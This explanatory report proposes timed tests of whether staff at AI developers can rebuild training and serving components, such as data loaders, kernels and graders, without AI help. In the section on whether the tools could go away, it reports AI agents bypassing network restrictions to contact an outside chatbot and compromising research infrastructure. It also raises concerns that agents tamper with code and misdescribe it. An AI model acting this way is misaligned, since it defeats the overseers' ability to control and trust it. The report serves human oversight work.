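# Testing whether people can rebuild AI training and serving systems without AI help

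## What is an unassisted rebuild test, and why would an AI developer run one?

In an unassisted rebuild test, people rebuild part of an AI development system without AI help while being timed. The organisers choose a component, such as the program that feeds data into a training run, and hide its code from the team taking the test. The team receives a description of what the component must do and access to the rest of the system, with AI assistants switched off. Timing stops when the rebuilt component meets a fidelity criterion, a rule fixed in advance for when it counts as equivalent to the original.

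The test is a proposed response to a recent worry that staff could be unable to rebuild or fix a system when they have to, because they did not write it and may not have read it. AI systems now write most of the new code at several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

### From a batch of data to an answer

The training stack is everything a developer uses to produce a model: data pipelines, model code, numerical libraries, cluster software and monitoring. The pipelines collect documents, remove duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. A data loader then reads the tokens from storage, shuffles them, packs them into sequences of equal length and sends each accelerator chip its share of the next batch.

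The model code runs the batch through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The arithmetic is done on the chip by kernels, small programs that each carry out one numerical operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The code compares the probabilities with the tokens that came next, works out how much each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and changes the weights to reduce it. Thousands of chips may each handle a slice of the batch, so a communication library has to combine their corrections before any weight changes. The cluster software restarts the job when a machine fails, and the monitoring plots the error so that people can spot sudden jumps. The job periodically saves a checkpoint from which training can resume. The checkpoint should hold the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the loader's position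 in the data.

Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts. Many of those tasks involve running code, so the stack also needs a service that supplies isolated containers for the model to work in.

The serving stack is the software that runs the finished model for users. A request reaches a router, which picks a machine that holds the model. The inference engine converts the request to tokens and batches it with other people's requests, because a chip wastes capacity when it serves one user at a time. It processes the prompt once and caches the intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The model produces probabilities for the next token, a sampling routine uses them to pick a token, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete.

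Many bugs in training and serving systems don't cause a crash. A data loader that repeats some documents produces a slightly worse model, and a sampler that rounds probabilities badly produces slightly worse answers.

### How much of the work AI does

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Some months earlier, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) put Google's share at 50%. These are the companies' own counts, and the share of code AI writes is weak evidence of who decided what the code should do. A closer measure is Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person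 supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

OpenAI measures its use of agents, AI systems that work through tasks by running code and using tools, in running time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, which is too generous, because an hour that an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as an hour that solves the problem. The figure amounts to 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, and many of those hours overlap. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial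 ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level of May. The August and October figures have different denominators, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them.

Success rates for each kind of work are more useful for choosing what to test. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a rate of 43% for building research infrastructure. Staff presumably keep more of their skill in writing serving code, where they still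 have to step in, than in monitoring training runs. This is a guess, because the success rates measure the agents' performance and not the staff's skill.

Asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another internal poll, also reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These preferences suggest that work would slow down a good deal without agents, but they don't show whether it would stop.

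Researchers now get answers faster, but the people who would field their questions in an outage are getting less practice, too. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and OpenAI says one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also declined.

Writing less code might not matter much if people still read it, but remarks by some AI lab employees suggest that they read less of it too. In January 2026 the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon said that AI wrote all of his code, in a post relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #153* (2026). Later that year, after OpenAI's Astra models arrived, he said that researchers had little choice but to have one Astra read what another had produced, and that a generation or so earlier "people were reading the code". His colleague Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely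 look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote both men, along with an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These remarks come from only three people, and people who post about their habits may not be typical. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more reserved account in March. He gave AI experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, but would not let it "design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

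Even the tools for storing code are becoming private to each company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic manages its growing volume of code in Scion, an in-house replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub that a small team built in five months. An engineer hired from elsewhere will probably know GitHub but will have to learn Scion.

### Does automation weaken oversight?

Chan and colleagues say that an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They call the ability to do this "oversight capacity", which includes expertise and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have this capacity but not use it, for instance because review takes too much time.

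Automation can improve a company's ability to oversee its research, but it can also weaken it. Agents that take over routine coding free researchers to check results, and they leave far more extensive logs and intermediate reasoning than any human colleague's notes. A company can also watch an agent continuously, which its employees would not tolerate. But automated research may produce results that people find harder to follow, and companies may employ fewer researchers to follow them. Those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to spot errors. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding, code reading and debugging, which gives some support to this last concern.

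Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is stronger. They propose metrics that would help settle the question, including how researchers spend their time and how often defects escape review. An unassisted rebuild test would also directly measure one factor, how much hands-on skill remains in the organisation, though not whether anyone uses that skill on an ordinary working day.

It makes sense to forget how a tool works once the tool is reliable. Few programmers could rebuild their compiler, the program that translates their code into a chip's own instructions, and hardly anyone worries about it. Chan and colleagues use higher-level languages, which let people write complex software without touching those instructions, as an analogy for how AI could help oversight. The analogy is fair up to a point, but compiler bugs are rare, as they note, while OpenAI's agents are not yet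 reliable on longer tasks. By the company's own estimate, the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October.

### Three claims that need three tests

A developer that passed a rebuild test might want to conclude that work could continue if it lost its AI tools, that its staff could detect and repair faults, and that its staff understand what they run. The data loader example shows that these are very different claims.

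To test whether work could continue, the organisers remove the loader, switch off the AI tools and time how long the team takes to build a new one that supplies the chips with correct batches at the speed the training run needs. The new loader may shuffle documents in another order or lay out its files differently, but that hardly matters here because the aim is to get training going again.

Organisers can test repair skills by leaving the original loader in place and breaking it. Suppose they alter it so that after each restart it returns to the beginning of its current file instead of the position saved in the checkpoint. Training continues, but some documents are repeated, so the model's error on them may even look a little better than it should. The organisers then measure how long it takes someone to notice, and whether that person finds the cause. Engineers who could write a good loader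 in a week might take longer than that to notice this fault.

To test understanding, the organisers might ask staff to predict how the existing data loader will behave. For example, if the run drops from 512 machines to 384 halfway through, which documents will the model see next, and will it skip or repeat any? Staff commit to an answer, and the organisers run the loader to check it. A team that can rebuild a loader from general knowledge can still fail this test if the original handles the case in an unusual way and nobody has read that part of the code. An engineer who predicts every answer correctly may also be very slow at writing a new loader by hand. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which contributors explain their work to an independent examiner without AI assistance. These audits are meant to test this kind of understanding rather than programming speed.

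A full rebuild therefore supports the claim about continuing work most directly. It also provides some evidence on the other two claims, because people who write a component learn where it tends to break. But a developer that cares mainly about hidden faults would do better to plant some and check whether people find them.

### Could the tools really go away?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use turns a model into a coding agent, so the pause covered the kind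 of system that researchers had been delegating their work to. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

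It was the second interruption of the summer. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused frontier inference in its research clusters for workloads that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Both interruptions came at short notice, and both happened because of the agents' behaviour.

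Neither the August restrictions nor the September pause amounted to work without AI. The pause applied to the most capable models, so OpenAI's researchers may well have turned to weaker ones during those 11 days, though the company has not published an account of how they worked. In the week after new security rules restricted Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, but larger allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop. The September repairs also depended on AI. OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon.

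That dependence is perhaps the best reason to run the test. A developer that suspects its AI agents of tampering with its code cannot rely on those agents to check it. It needs people who can read the code and, in the worst case, replace it without AI help.

### Has anyone run one?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have run or proposed an unassisted rebuild test, though some may have run one privately. More broadly, Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes demonstrated human understanding a condition for continuing development.

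The proposals closest to an unassisted rebuild test would test other things. Lin and colleagues (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues discuss, suggest periodic checks of comprehension without AI assistance, but do not specify how a frontier developer should run them. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its research and checks whether its safeguards catch the attempt. That exercise tests the safeguards more than the skills of the people responsible for them.

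Outside evaluators are now getting the sort of access a rebuild test would need. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave and work internally. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can receive source code, checkpoints and time with the responsible engineers, depending on the evaluation. Their first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use.

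## Which parts of the stack should the test cover?

Few developers could spare the staff to rebuild an entire stack as an exercise. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, just one of the languages its engineers use to write them, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by a team at the company. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip. At two weeks each, replacing all of Meta's Triton kernels would take more than 300 person-years. Organisers therefore have to choose a few parts of the stack and decide how much of each to remove.

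### Ten layers and their public substitutes

The training and serving stacks divide roughly into ten layers. The public substitutes in the table are common choices, and most have rivals.

| Layer | What people would have to rebuild | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Programs that extract text, remove duplicates and junk, and mix sources in set proportions | datatrove or NeMo Curator, without the company's own filters and proportions |
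| Tokenizer | The routine that splits text into tokens, and the vocabulary that gives each token its number | SentencePiece |
| Model and optimiser code | The network's equations, the rule that updates the weights, and the code that spreads both across chips | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Kernels and compilers | A fast version of each operation for each type of chip, and the software that translates it into chip instructions | Triton, FlashAttention, FlashInfer |
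| Communication between chips | Routines that combine results from thousands of chips and cope with slow or broken links | NCCL, for NVIDIA chips |
| Job scheduling and checkpointing | Software that assigns machines to jobs, saves their state and restarts them after a failure | Slurm or Kubernetes, with PyTorch's checkpointing tools |
| Reinforcement learning environments and graders | Tasks, the containers they run in, and programs that score the model's attempts | verl or TRL for the training loop, but not the company's own tasks and graders |
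| Evaluation | Test questions, the code that puts them to the model, and the scoring rules | Inspect, LM Evaluation Harness |
| Inference engine | Batching, caching and sampling for many users at once | vLLM, SGLang |
| Monitoring | Software that collects measurements from machines and models, plots them and raises alarms | Prometheus, Grafana |

A public substitute may work but run slowly. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that one entry in a 2026 contest for AI-written kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a public kernel library. The kernel handled mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. A developer that lost this kernel and switched to FlashInfer would run the operation at 58% of its former speed. The usual gap may be smaller, because the entrants were specifically trying to beat FlashInfer's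 version.

Some public software won't run on a company's chips without further work. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes how OpenAI developed its first inference chip, Jalapeño, together with the model, serving software, memory and network. An engine such as vLLM would probably need new kernels to run on a chip like that. OpenAI also buys computing power from many suppliers, so it could move some of the work to other chips if it had spare ones.

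### Parts that AI has already designed

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that improves programs by trial and error. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic evaluators run and score each new version. A database stores the versions and selects some for the next round of prompts. This method works for problems where a computer can score the answer. That includes a lot of infrastructure work, because engineers mostly want a kernel to run faster or more jobs to fit on the same machines.

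AlphaEvolve found a rule that helps Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 Google had used the rule in production for over a year, and it was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's main family of models, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google chip.

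Google could probably manage without the Borg rule or the faster Gemini kernel. Replacing the rule with what Google used before would lose 0.7% of its capacity, and doing the same with the kernel would slow Gemini training by about 1%. The Borg rule is also simple, readable code, so engineers may find it easier to explain than much of what their colleagues write.

Google's use of the agent has since grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls it a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says that one circuit it proposed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The agent also took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to delete when fast memory fills up. Comparable work had previously taken people months, which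 gives a rough idea of how long people might need to do such work without the agent. In July 2026, Google product manager Anant Nawalgaria announced the agent's general release to cloud customers.

OpenAI has handed more of its serving stack to AI. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, which together with other kernel work cut serving costs by 20%. Sol also helped tune request routing and searched for the best serving configuration for each kind of workload. Engineers had relied on broad rules for this because there were too many configurations to try. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a smaller model that proposes several tokens ahead for the main one to verify, and raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it does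 not give the baseline costs. OpenAI has invested in verification tools, such as the open-source FpSan, to check Sol's kernels.

Meta's KernelEvolve agent writes production kernels for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta, and has cut development time from weeks to hours. But these kernels serve models that recommend content and rank adverts, not large language models.

Other evidence suggests AI is still poor at this work without help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, tested six coding agents on 30 operations taken from production traffic at Alibaba. The best agent reached 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical top speed, and none matched the kernels Alibaba was already using. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the agents' lack of hardware knowledge. When they gave an agent reference kernels, optimisation notes and a better search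 procedure, its kernels for two attention operations beat the hand-tuned ones. (Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.) OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in the two languages it uses. The share of kernel work done by AI probably varies a great deal between companies, so a developer should check its own records.

AI has also begun to design monitoring tools, at least in research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They had to work out why its designs lagged on measures it was not optimising. People who rebuild such a part should not treat the original's score on the optimised measure as proof that it worked well.

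### Choosing a layer

When choosing a layer, organisers should consider what fails without it, how much of it AI wrote, how many people can explain it, how fast it changes, and whether a public version would make the test trivial.

A part of the stack that uses little chip time can be as hard to do without as one that uses a lot. In Alibaba's traffic, five operations took about 64% of the chip time, and a single attention operation took 36%. But Meta's advertising models also depend on more than 200 small operations that prepare data. These need little computing power, yet if a new chip lacks just one of them, Meta may have to delay a model's launch or prepare the data on separate machines. Using separate machines adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to each request, in a service that has to answer in under 100 milliseconds.

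A company's version history should show how much of a layer AI wrote and whether an older version by people still exists. A rebuild test is more useful for parts that AI wrote from scratch, because engineers have no human version to restore. If AI only improved a human design, as with the Gemini kernel, they can go back to the old one and accept the lost speed.

The number of people who can explain a layer may fall without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says teams now use agents to resolve infrastructure problems that once needed specialist support, so fewer people may learn how those systems fail. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the people still changing it should have about two months to show they understand it. Organisers could prioritise any layer that only one or two people can explain.

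Knowledge goes out of date fastest in layers that change often, such as kernels. Meta gets a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and engineers have to redesign kernels for each one. A pass on last year's kernels is therefore weak evidence that people can rebuild this year's.

If a good public version of a part exists, the team could install that instead of rebuilding the part. A developer testing whether work could continue should allow this and time the switch, while one testing its engineers' skills should forbid it or choose another part.

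The table below scores three layers from 0 to 3 on each criterion, and a higher score means a stronger reason to test that layer. These are invented scores for a developer that has let AI rewrite its serving kernels.

| Criterion | Tokenizer | Serving kernels | Reinforcement learning environments and graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if lost | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Share written by AI | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortage of people who can explain it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
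| Speed of change | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lack of a public version | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The tokenizer makes a poor test, even though a model is useless without it. Textbooks describe its methods, public software implements them, and it rarely changes during a model's life because the model has learned what each token number stands for. The company would do better to keep a safe copy of the vocabulary.

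The other two layers have the same total score, for different reasons. Without its kernels, the developer can't serve users until it installs slower public ones. Without its environments and graders, it can still serve users but can't continue the training that uses them, and nobody outside has a copy. The developer therefore has to decide for itself whether to protect the service or the research first. If it has no preference, it should start with the kernels, because it is easier to check whether a kernel gives the right numbers at the right speed than whether a grader rewards the right behaviour.

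### How much to take out

Organisers also have to decide how much to remove. In an inference engine, the least they could sensibly remove is one function, such as the sampling routine. Rewriting it is close to an ordinary programming exercise, because the team can see all the code around it.

In a larger test, organisers remove one component but keep its interfaces, the agreed ways in which other code calls it. They might delete the cache manager, which controls where each conversation's intermediate results are stored and when they are discarded. The rest of the engine still works, so organisers can plug in the team's version and compare it with the original under the same traffic. But the interfaces reveal part of the design. If the engine calls a function that returns how many users share a block of memory, the team learns that the original let users share blocks.

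Removing the whole inference engine takes away those clues, so the team has to decide how to divide up the work. At the greatest depth, the team also loses the surrounding code and gets only a written specification. This comes closest to a real loss, but the result also depends on how accurate the specification is. Bodkin and colleagues note that no frontier developer publishes measures of how well its documentation matches its code. A team may fail at this depth because the specification is outdated, so someone should check it against the original system before the test starts.

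Yang and colleagues' benchmark is a useful example of how to remove a single component. For each operation, an agent sees a correct but unoptimised version written in PyTorch, the standard public library for machine learning, along with a list of the sizes to support and a program that generates inputs. It doesn't see where the production kernel came from, how fast that kernel runs or the figures used for scoring. With that information, it could look up the original by name or tune its answer to the scoring formula. Organisers of a rebuild test would need to hide more, including old branches, copies in other projects and tests written for the original.

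They should also read the code that passes. One model in the benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max, gave correct results 84.8% of the time but used the required kernel language only 43.8% of the time. Much of the agents' apparent success came from calling PyTorch's existing routines. A human team under time pressure might similarly reuse a forgotten copy of the original.

### Faults between components

Two rebuilt components can each pass their own tests and still fail together. In reinforcement learning, the inference engine generates the model's attempts, calculating the probability of each token as it does so. The training code then recalculates those probabilities, and the usual update rules compare the two sets. If different teams rebuild the engine and the training code, each component could be within the permitted rounding error of the original, but one might err upwards and the other downwards.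 The gap between them can then be twice what either test allowed. The training code would treat that gap as a real change in the model and could adjust the weights wrongly.

Other faults come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. A new data loader might record its position as a number of documents, while the checkpointing code expects a number of tokens. Either unit is sensible, but testing each component alone would miss the mismatch, because each test would use the unit that component's team had in mind.

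The closest published evidence is about speed. OpenAI says it checks whether a change improves "the whole system rather than an isolated benchmark", because an efficient model can still be expensive to run if the software distributes requests badly. Correctness probably has the same problem, although nobody appears to have measured how often separately tested rebuilds fail when engineers combine them.

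Organisers can catch some of these faults by removing two neighbouring components at once and having different teams rebuild them, as would probably happen in a real emergency. They can also finish every test with a short run of the complete stack, including a forced restart. Neither method would catch faults that appear only when the stack runs on thousands of chips.

### How many components to test

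A developer that wants to know about its whole stack, and not just its riskiest layer, can draw components at random. Suppose that a share p of them would fail a rebuild test. Each draw then passes with probability 1 − p, and n draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have probability d of finding at least one failure, the developer needs

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. If 10% of components would fail, 22 draws give a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. Bodkin and colleagues, who present the same calculation for their comprehension audits, need 45 draws if the failure rate is 5% and nine if it is 25%.

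Twenty-two audits may be feasible, because each takes a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, but 22 rebuilds could take years of staff time. If 10% of components would fail, three rebuilds have only a 27% chance of finding a failure. Three passes would be strong evidence about the components tested, but the developer could say with 90% confidence only that no more than about 54% of all its components would fail.

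The formula assumes random draws and independent results. The results might not be independent if organisers saved effort by drawing components in pairs from the same subsystem, because a single departed engineer might have been the only person who understood both. If the members of each pair always passed or failed together, 22 tests would provide only as much information as 11, and the chance of finding a failure would fall from 90% to 69%. Using one team for every test causes a similar problem, since a weak team may fail everything. A short list of components needs fewer draws, because nobody tests the same one twice. If four out of 40 components would fail, 17 draws are enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

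Choosing components by risk works better when failures are rare and the organisers have good clues about where they are. Suppose that 5% of all components would fail, but 20% of those that lost their main expert in the past year would. Testing only components that lost their expert cuts the number of tests needed from 45 to 11. If the clues are bad, though, organisers could find fewer failures than random selection would, because they could repeatedly test parts that people understand well.

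A study of open-source AI projects by Bodkin and colleagues suggests which clues might help. In the first half of 2026, people reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. They reviewed less than 30% of those from accounts that submit changes in bulk, or about 40% when the study followed a fixed set of active projects. Signs of AI use were a weaker clue, because people reviewed only a slightly smaller share of the changes that had them, and the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Comments per line of code fell by more than half for both groups after early 2024. If a developer's private code follows the same pattern, the developer might learn more from whether a change came from a bulk account than from whether AI wrote it. It could also look at where defects have escaped review, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues want companies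 to track.

Organisers can't use a risk-based sample to estimate how much of the whole stack would fail, because they deliberately chose components that seemed likely to fail. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random or by sampling from each part of the organisation, and reporting them separately from those chosen for risk. The same split would suit a rebuild test, although a developer that can run only two or three rebuilds should probably use them all on its riskiest components.

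## What counts as working without AI help?

Even with coding assistants switched off, the team may still read manuals that AI wrote, call libraries that contain AI-written code and run everything on kernels that AI designed. Organisers have to decide how much of this to remove. Removing more makes the test more expensive and less like an emergency the developer might face.

### A ladder of exclusion

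Each rung in the table keeps all the bans above it.

| Rung | What it tests | What it costs | When it stops being realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live assistant | Whether staff can do the work with everything the company has already written down | Slower work during the test | When the company could switch to another model it trusts |
| No AI-written documentation | Whether people know the system, or have their own records of it | Time to find and remove documents and to write a new specification | When the documents would survive the emergency and staff have reason to trust them |
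| No AI-written code in the tools | Whether staff could work if they distrusted code from AI | Older or rewritten libraries and internal tools | When nobody can tell which code AI wrote |
| No AI-designed kernels or compilers | Whether people can supply the layers closest to the chip | Slower training and serving | When no human-written version runs on the company's chips |
| Only software from before a cut-off date | Whether people could start again from a base older than AI coding | Old chips and years of lost improvements | When the old software can't run current models or hardware |

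Barring live AI assistants would deprive researchers of technical help as well as slow their coding. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. Their requests to AI for technical help had grown notably since January. Some developers may refuse to take part.

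Without AI, staff who now search the codebase by asking an agent would also lose their search tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the group without AI the same interface as everyone else, with the AI features disabled. Organisers of a rebuild test could likewise provide ordinary code search, so that they don't mistake the lack of a search tool for a lack of skill. Bodkin and colleagues would let people in a comprehension audit use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it. That suits a 90-minute interview about existing code, but in a rebuild people should work out which files matter themselves, because that is a large part of the job.

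AI-written code is hard to keep out of public tools. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that people submitted to AI projects on GitHub in the second quarter of 2026, and in none from early 2024. Organisers who want tools without AI code will usually have to set a cut-off date and use versions released before it.

A ban on AI-designed kernels is most disruptive when there is no earlier human-written version to go back to. A company that has only used AI-designed kernels on a new chip would have to write replacements before it could do anything else. Banning AI-designed software also wouldn't remove any work AI did on the design of the chip.

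A cut-off date for software is simple to enforce, but it can rule out newer hardware. GitHub previewed Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in June 2021. NVIDIA's programming toolkit, CUDA, did not support the company's H100 chip until October 2022. A team restricted to software from before Copilot would therefore have to use an older generation of chips, even if it didn't have to follow the strictest rule, which is to first rebuild its compilers from trusted source code.

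A developer that suspects one model of tampering can choose a much later cutoff date. If the model first had access to the company's code in March 2026, the team could use everything that existed in February and keep its current chips. Most developers should start by barring live assistants, because live assistants are the AI help they are most likely to lose.

### AI as engineer and AI as ingredient

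A total ban on AI would change what the team is rebuilding, because developers use AI as part of the training process as well as to write and debug code. Other models clean the training data, write some of it and grade the new model's answers.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and methods behind its Olmo 3 models, and they show how common this is. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected 238 million PDFs and used a model called olmOCR to turn them into text. The team then used Google's Gemma 3 models to look for private information and identify each document's type, and removed 4.9% of the remaining documents based on the results. A small classifier, trained on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations, scored web pages for quality.

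AI wrote much of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data after the main training run. Of its 100 billion tokens, about 57.5 billion came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, although 5 billion of those came from Flan, which people made by fitting existing datasets into question templates. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about mathematics and GPT-4o-mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

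Some developers use even more synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a model entirely on synthetic text, so a ban on AI would leave a team using it with no dataset. One reason to use synthetic text is that it can score higher for educational value. When a classifier rated 100 English documents from each of several collections, the synthetic collection averaged 2.23 out of 5, and the next best of the four reported averaged 1.72.

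Developers also commonly have another model score answers when a program can't simply check whether they are right. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning includes general chat, which produces answers of this kind.

A team that rebuilds a data pipeline correctly can still get a different dataset, possibly a worse one, if it has to replace one of the inputs. Ettinger and colleagues remade three public datasets that they could not use freely, and compared them with the originals in short training runs. One remake used Qwen3 instead of Meta's Llama to rewrite mathematical text. It raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though it also contained more data. But their remake of a Python dataset raised scores on a coding benchmark by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

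The protocol should therefore allow ingredient models and fix their versions and settings. The table proposes a rule for each use.

| Use of AI | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Extracting text, removing private data, scoring quality | Allow the original model, but only the pipeline may call it |
| Writing or rewriting training data | Supply stored output, unless the team is rebuilding this part of the pipeline; then allow the original model on inputs the organisers have chosen |
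| Grading answers | Allow the original grader, and have people check a sample of its grades |
| Producing the trained model's own answers | Allow, using a fixed set of prompts |
| Writing, explaining, reviewing or debugging the team's code | Ban |

A team could use an AI model for engineering help even if the model is only allowed as part of the training pipeline. For example, Olmo 3's pipeline for Python data uses a model to tidy the style of existing programs and then optimise them. An engineer who slipped a half-finished data loader into the input might get back an improved version. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the inputs and logging every call to the model.

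A team that gets its inference engine working may be able to use it to run a coding assistant again. To prevent this, organisers can restrict the team to fixed prompts or supply a model too small to write useful code.

If the developer distrusts an ingredient model, the team should use another model or output stored before the suspicion arose. Organisers should then expect the rebuilt data to differ from the original.

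### Documents that AI wrote

An explanation that an AI assistant wrote last month can help a team as much as one it gives during the test. If the team has a full AI-written account of the original design, passing the test may show only that the account is good and that engineers can follow it.

Barring these documents can make the test unfair, though. When agents built a component, their notes, code comments and logs may be the only record of why it works as it does. A team that fails without them might succeed in a real outage, when the files would still be on the server.

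A developer testing whether work could continue without AI should allow any document that would survive the loss it is preparing for. A developer testing what its staff know should remove AI-written documents. If the developer suspects a model of tampering, it should at least remove the documents that model wrote, because the model's descriptions of its own code may be false.

Removing AI-written documents takes some care, because many began as a person's outline that AI filled in. Organisers could exclude every document written after staff began drafting with AI, unless its author confirms writing it unaided. They should also strip AI-written comments from the surrounding code and hide the agents' logs. Someone who knows the original system then has to write a specification by hand, or the team won't know what to build.

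Organisers can learn more by running the same task with and without the AI-written documents. Two teams of similar experience get the same handwritten specification, and one also gets the documents. If only the team with the documents passes, the company probably depends on them and should have people check them against the code. If the team with the documents does worse, they may be misleading. A single pair of teams is weak evidence, because one team may just be better.

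Smaller tasks would give a fairer comparison. METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), mostly used a simulated coin flip to decide whether a developer could use AI on each task. Organisers could divide a component into 20 functions and flip a coin for each to decide whether the engineer sees the AI's notes. The same people would work under both conditions, so differences in skill would matter less. However, the notes on one function might reveal the design of another, and rewriting functions one at a time doesn't test whether anyone can design the whole component.

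### Keeping AI out of the room

Organisers need to do more than tell people not to use AI. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a remote experiment in which researchers told some freelance developers not to use AI but could not verify that they complied. The freelancers knew they would be paid, so they had little reason to cheat. A company's own engineers may have more reason to cheat if a failure would embarrass their department.

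Isolated machines are safer, but disconnecting them from the internet is not enough at an AI developer, because its internal network holds trained models and the chips to run them. Organisers also need to block the team's access to model weights and internal inference services, remove AI features from the code editor and collect phones at the door.

The team will still need public software. Team members can install it from a frozen package mirror, a copy of a public software library as it stood on a chosen day. The mirror keeps out newer versions and gives every team the same tools.

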